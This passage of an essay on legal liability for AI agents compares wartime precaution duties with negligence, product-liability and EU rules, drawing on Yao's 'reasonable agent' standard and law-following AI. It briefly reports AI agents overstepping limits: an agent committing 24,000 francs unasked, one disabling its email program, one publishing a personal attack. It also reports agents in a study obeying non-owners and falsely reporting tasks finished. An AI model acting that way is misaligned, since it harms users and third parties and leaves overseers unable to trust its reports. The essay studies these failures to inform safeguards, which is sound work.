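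At those rates, asking for a $5 confirmation is worthwhile only if the records are worth more than $625. An agent that asks before deleting every temporary file wastes money and trains employees to approve requests without reading them.

Careless approval also matters for causation. If the firm left out the confirmation, but the employee would have approved the deletion without looking, the omission did not cause the loss. The client could still argue that a careful firm would have used an effective confirmation, for instance one that showed whether another copy existed and when someone had last opened the file.

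Industry custom also affects the result. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm that working radios would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. However, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe research in which people judging negligence gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. Language models judged in much the same way. A firm whose competitors all skip confirmations might therefore persuade a jury that it was careful, even if it was negligent under the formula.

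Another open question is whether to compare an agent with a careful person at all, since software can outperform people at many tasks. O'Keefe and colleagues report a proposal to treat an AI system's conduct as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the combined average for people and AI systems doing the same activity. That standard would become stricter as systems improved, but, like the proposed limit on error rates for military software, it would not cap the total number of losses. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the related point that conduct that is harmless when people do it may be harmful when AI systems do it much faster or more often.

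### What courts have decided

The best-known rulings concern AI advice, and in them the duty to check the advice depends on who received it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It saw no reason why the customer should have checked one part of the airline's website against another.

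Courts have less sympathy for professionals who rely on AI output without checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers suing an airline filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, although they had the training and means to look the cases up. The New York judge penalised them for abandoning their role as gatekeepers and for continuing to defend the citations after others questioned whether the cases existed. The ruling concerned lawyers' conduct in court, not negligence, but it is the nearest civilian equivalent to a commander approving a target that nobody has verified.

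In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the design of a chatbot after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss her product-liability claim. The judge distinguished the chatbot's words from design features such as the lack of age checks, and declined at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court will not rule on whether the design was defective.

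When a machine acts by itself, the nearest person can be held liable regardless of how much control they had. Mukherjee and Chang illustrate this with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been distracted, so the charge had some basis, but a reviewer with seconds to approve each of an agent's actions could end up in a similar position with much less fault.

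California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence, as Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI*. The law doesn't settle how to divide the loss among them.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

In Yao's main example of that problem, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

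Yao would have a court start with the agent's log and find the step that caused the harm. The court would then ask whether a person set the goal, whether a chain of smaller tasks connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it had serious consequences that nobody had confirmed. The answers would determine which existing rule applies.

If the agent chose an unauthorised way to reach an authorised goal, as in Davos, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose client generally isn't liable for how the contractor does the job. If the agent gave advice that a person then followed, the closest comparison is a professional relying on a consultant. If the agent abandoned the user's goal, Yao compares it to an employee who leaves work on a "frolic" of their own, for which the employer isn't liable. If the software is only a tool under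 step-by-step human control, ordinary product law applies.

These comparisons explain well why the user should not always pay, but they are less helpful for identifying who should. A human contractor or employee can be sued, but an agent can't, so Yao moves the liability to the developer or the company that deployed the agent. That may be sensible, since those companies can add safeguards, but it is a policy choice that doesn't follow from the old rules.

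The proposed standard of care for developers has four parts, which Yao calls architectural commitments. The first is a confirmation gate, which means the agent must describe an action and get explicit approval before taking it if the action is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. A user may knowingly relax this requirement by switching to an autonomous mode, and would then bear more of the blame. But permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover inventing damaging claims about a stranger.

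The second commitment, which Yao calls epistemic transparency, requires an agent that gives advice to show its sources and confidence and to flag areas where its training data were thin. The third, runtime grounding, requires the agent to keep checking during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Developers could implement this with permissions that expire, limits on the number of actions, or a separate program that reviews the agent's work.

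The fourth commitment is a tamper-evident log of instructions, actions and approvals. If the log is missing or selective, a court could presume that the missing records would have hurt the case of the party that controlled them. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission drew the same kind of inference against Eritrea over the Mekele raid.

Yao notes that the coding tools Claude Code and Codex can already require approval before they run commands or use the network. These approval requirements are based on technical risk, though, so they may not cover a payment or an accusation that is technically simple but has serious consequences.

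Yao argues that courts could audit the standard easily, because they would only have to look for specific features. Checking only for features is also the standard's main weakness, because a developer could pass the audit with a gate that interrupts the user 200 times a day and prevents almost no mistakes. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation gates and that nobody has yet tested the standard against real behaviour. A better audit would plant some wrong deletions to see whether users catch them, much as an army can test its reviewers with civilians' files. The trigger for confirmation is also too broad if read literally, since permanently deleting even a worthless file is irreversible. The Hand formula would help by limiting confirmations to actions where a mistake would be likely or harmful enough to justify them.

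### Fault in the design

A court deciding whether someone was negligent asks what that person intended, foresaw and failed to prevent, but an AI agent has no legal personality and its developer may never have considered the particular harm. Mukherjee and Chang propose "operational agency", which means treating the system's design as evidence about the people who built and deployed it.

Under the framework, an agent's goals are evidence of intent, its predictions are evidence of foresight, and its safeguards are evidence of care. For example, rewarding a system for getting around copyright protections suggests that its developers had a deliberate purpose, while instructing it to maximise engagement at all costs suggests recklessness or negligence. For cases with many agents, Mukherjee and Chang add a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, so that a court can trace harm back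 through them to human choices.

Mukherjee and Chang's second pillar supplies numbers that the Hand formula usually lacks. Suppose the accounting firm's agent logged a 30 per cent chance that the folder was the only copy, then deleted it because no rule required it to stop. The expected loss was $60,000, and the developer could have added a rule cheaply. They think this developer is in a worse position than the tug owners, who had failed to buy radios, because the developer already had the warning and ignored it.

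Under this approach, a developer can remove evidence of foresight by removing risk scores from the logs, so the framework also needs something like Yao's logging duty.

Mukherjee and Chang would also count the knowledge in a model's training data towards what its developer should have foreseen, though they accept that courts still have to work out the limits. A model trained on much of the internet has processed text about almost every danger. If courts attributed all of it to the developer, almost every accident would count as foreseeable, and the test would no longer separate foreseeable accidents from unforeseeable ones. A logged warning about this particular folder is far stronger evidence of foreseeability than a paragraph about backups somewhere in the training data.

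### Should the agent have duties of its own?

Both proposals leave the duty with people and companies. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should also place duties on AI agents and require developers to design agents that comply. Such an agent would refuse illegal instructions and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones.

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AI with an "AI henchman", an agent that is loyal to its user and breaks the law whenever that seems worth the risk. Liability might not deter a henchman's user, who may be anonymous or a government with legal immunity. A human employee may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, and the law relies on such refusals. Under ordinary agency law, an agent has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders. According to *The Law-Following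 AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately relied on this orthodox doctrine.

*Law-Following AI* makes a fairly limited proposal. It would make agents "legal actors", which have duties but no rights, rather than legal persons. It would let them take some legal risks, and its strongest claims are about agents that exercise government power. In response to the objection that an agent is only a tool, the paper argues that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but the law could reasonably require a knife to retract its blade if it could recognise a murder and do so.

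A more serious objection is that duties should rest only on those who can answer for them. An agent can't go to prison, and it has only the money someone gives it. Participants at the workshop that O'Keefe and colleagues describe worried that giving duties to AI would draw attention away from its developers. Others there doubted that duties could work without some rights, since a fair finding that an agent broke the law might require letting it present a defence. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers agents that hire people to carry out parts of a crime. Krook finds it unsatisfying to hold the agents responsible, and would instead hold the users, developers and hired people responsible.

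The objection is right about who should answer for the harm, but it doesn't count against the design requirement. A legislature can require companies to build agents that refuse to commit fraud, just as it requires carmakers to fit brakes, without giving the agent a legal duty of its own. *Law-Following AI* says that developers and users should have to ensure that their agents follow the law, so the two sides may want agents built in much the same way. If the agent had its own duty, a company might tell a court that the agent had breached it, which is close to what Air Canada tried. Keeping the duty on the company avoids that argument.

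### European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to recover losses caused by AI. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, now including software and AI, regardless of fault. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December that year.

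Several countries may miss the deadline. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third of countries had published draft bills by June. As of 4 December, Austria's government still hadn't put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so until a country passes its own law, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

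According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the new rules cover psychological harm and property damage of any amount, and include presumptions that help claimants prove a defect. A manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update while it still controls the software.

The rules would not help everyone an agent harms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. It cites JPMorgan, which makes the client bear losses from its AI agent. The directive covers destroyed data only if the data were not for professional use, so the accounting firm's client would have to sue for breach of contract or negligence. The directive would not cover Heyneman's payment to the Davos organisers either.

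A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in such cases, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents involving agents. Lawmakers are divided, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament as saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

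The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they cause harm. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article explicitly mentions automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, it generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement is stricter than anything in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I.

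EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the act began on 2 August. Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, may not apply yet, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, for many uses until as late as December 2027. "High-risk" also covers only certain products and uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that tidies files would normally fall outside it. The act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 does not cover targeting software.

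### From precautions in attack to an agent's conduct

Yao bases the four commitments on tort law and the philosophy of planning, not on the law of war. The workshop on law-following AI discussed the law of war mainly to consider whether autonomous weapons could comply with it. Pairing each wartime precaution with a civilian one is therefore an inference, even where a source supports the civilian duty.

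| In an attack | For a civilian agent | Support for the civilian duty |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Check the facts and who gave the instruction | Yao proposes source checks; requiring independent evidence is an inference |
| Choose the means that harm civilians least | Prefer a reversible step | Inference, supported by the product-law test of a safer alternative design |
| Warn civilians | Tell affected people in time to object | Inference |
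| Cancel or suspend if facts change | Pause in a safe state and ask again | Yao; Article 14 for high-risk systems |
| Keep the commander reasonably well informed | Show confidence, sources and gaps | Yao |

An agent should at least check who is giving an instruction and look at the result before reporting success. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers interacted with six agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of isolated computers. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and in several cases reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The study shows that such failures happen but not how often, and it used models from early 2026. A user's confirmation does not replace checking the facts, because the user may be wrong about them too. In the accounting example, the agent could compare the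 contents of the two files before asking anyone.

Taking a reversible step can be better than asking for confirmation. Suppose the agent archives files for 30 days instead of deleting them, and the client notices 95 per cent of mistakes in that time. The expected loss on the $200,000 records falls from $2,000 to $100, so a $5 confirmation is still worthwhile. On records worth $5,000, it falls from $50 to $2.50, which is less than the confirmation costs. Archiving therefore protects the client and reduces the number of questions, so employees are more likely to read those that remain.

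One agent in the experiment was asked to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting a single email, so it disabled its email program entirely. The secret remained accessible. A less drastic option was to tell its owner that it could not do the job.

None of the proposals covers warnings to outsiders in much detail. Yao's gate informs the user, but an agent's actions often affect other people too. Before deleting shared records, an agent could notify everyone who had opened them recently and wait a day. A lack of response would not count as consent, just as civilians who stay after a warning remain legally protected.

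Warning a person about a harmful action is sometimes no substitute for holding back. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Warning him first would only have added a threat. The relevant precaution was for someone to read the post before publication, which the agent's operator reportedly had not done.

Stopping also takes planning. In October 2023 a self-driving Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and misclassified the collision. Mukherjee and Chang describe how it therefore began its standard safety manoeuvre of pulling over, which injured the pedestrian further by dragging them underneath the car. Office agents face a milder version of this problem. An agent moving records between systems should copy them, check the copies and only then delete the originals, so that an interruption at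 any point leaves at least one good set.

The civilian proposals address uncertainty more clearly than Article 57, which has no separate duty to disclose doubt. Yao would hold a developer responsible for an interface that presented guesses as facts. The European Court found much the same fault with the soldiers' briefing in *McCann*.

### Where the comparison fails

A commander may lawfully order a strike that will probably kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive and no feasible precaution would avoid it. A company has no comparable permission. It may run an agent that has a small chance of accidentally destroying a stranger's records, because negligence law tolerates risks that would be too burdensome to remove. But if the agent plans to destroy those records to finish a job, the company can't justify this by showing that the job was worth more than the records. It needs the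 owner's consent or legal authority.

Someone who damages another person's property to protect their own in an emergency may have to pay for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay. The law of war has no general rule of this kind, so a state that took every feasible precaution and caused no excessive harm usually owes the victims no compensation.

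Compensation also makes it easier to weigh precautions against harm. The Hand formula resembles Wolf's test for a feasible precaution, except that a civil court can often measure both the burden of the precaution and the expected harm in money, and can then order someone to pay compensation. That advantage largely disappears when an agent's mistake might kill someone, because money can't restore a life.

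The two settings also differ in consent. Heyneman could have given his agent a budget and accepted the risk of a bad deal, but civilians near a target have not agreed to any risk. Even in civil law, a user can accept risks to their own money or files but not to other people's. Third parties are therefore the closest civilian equivalent to bystanders in war, and an agent's developer should be most cautious about risks to them.

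Under strict liability, a company may have to pay compensation even if it took good precautions. Suppose a company tests an update to a heating-control agent as carefully as anyone could expect but misses a defect, and a customer is burned. The company would have a good defence to a negligence claim. Under the new EU rules, it would generally have to compensate the customer unless it could show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. By contrast, an attacker who makes the required effort to verify a target has met that wartime duty, even if the target turns out to be wrong.

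Finally, civilian agents can seldom cite an enemy's speed as a reason to take less care, though stopping a cyberattack or a fraudulent transfer can be an exception. A bank's agent may have only seconds to block a payment, and no time to ask the customer. But the bank can hold the money, tell the customer and release it an hour later if the payment was genuine. Urgency justifies that temporary hold, but it would not justify closing the account and deleting its history before anyone had checked.
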